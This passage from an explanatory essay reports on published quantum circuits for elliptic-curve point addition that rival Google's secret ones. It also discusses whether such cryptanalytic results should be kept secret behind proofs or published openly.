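On 1 June 2026, about two months after Google's announcement, a researcher in France published two circuits of nearly the same size as Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes one with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million. They need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates.

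The main saving comes from splitting the division into two stages. The first stage runs Euclid's algorithm, which reduces a pair of numbers by repeated subtraction and halving, and records each decision. The second stage replays those decisions on another pair of numbers to get the result. The circuit never has to hold both pairs at once, so it needs fewer qubits.

Schrottenloher published the code and tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs without a failure. This rules out an error rate above about 0.03% with 95% confidence. For speed, his simulation replaced parts of the circuit with ordinary arithmetic, so it didn't test every gate. But anyone can inspect the design and run further tests, which was impossible with Google's circuits.

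Trail of Bits later built real reversible circuits from his design and ran them through Google's simulator. Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* describes one that uses 1,169 qubits and about 2.09 million Toffoli gates, slightly fewer of each than either of Google's circuits.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people and their AI agents took part in the public competition. By late July the best circuit needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates, though for a simpler version of the task. A later circuit that can be used in a full attack needs 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million gates, and it passed 100,000 fresh tests. Google's comparable figures are 1,441 qubits and 2.3 million gates. The researchers don't claim a strict improvement, because Google published only upper limits and the two groups count some operations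 differently.

The open circuits are strong evidence that point addition can be done with as few resources as Google said, but they don't prove that Google already had such circuits in March. If Google ever releases its circuits, comparing them with the published hashes could settle that.

### Whether to keep such a result secret

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the more efficient method, congratulated him. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says he hadn't expected the secret to last the year. The team had already described the central technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and he knew that somebody could combine the two.

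He gives three further reasons why secrecy is likely to fail:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts many more people to the problem. The public competition was a direct result of Google's paper.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because researchers no longer have to wonder whether they are wasting their time.
- The proof tells criminals and hostile governments whom to threaten for the details.

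His conclusion is "We should just publish openly."

There is still a good case for proofs of this kind. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* argues that they let researchers warn people about a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Succinct sells the technology, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Without a proof, Google would have had to choose between publishing the design and asking people to trust an alarming estimate.

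Two months of secrecy gave cryptocurrency users little protection, because replacing a cryptocurrency's signatures takes much longer. The same delay could be enough for an ordinary software fault. Trail of Bits cites a common recommendation to wait 30 days after a patch becomes available before publishing the details.

I think Gidney is right about this case, but his reasons apply less well to other secrets. Google's circuits combined published techniques, so another expert could work out equivalent ones. Nobody can reconstruct a hospital's patient files that way, and a proof about those files could keep them private indefinitely.

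Trail of Bits also credits Google with publishing its simulator and clear instructions, without which Ryan could not have found the flaws. Anyone who wants others to rely on such a proof should do the same, because a checker who can't see the circuit needs to examine the program that tested it.
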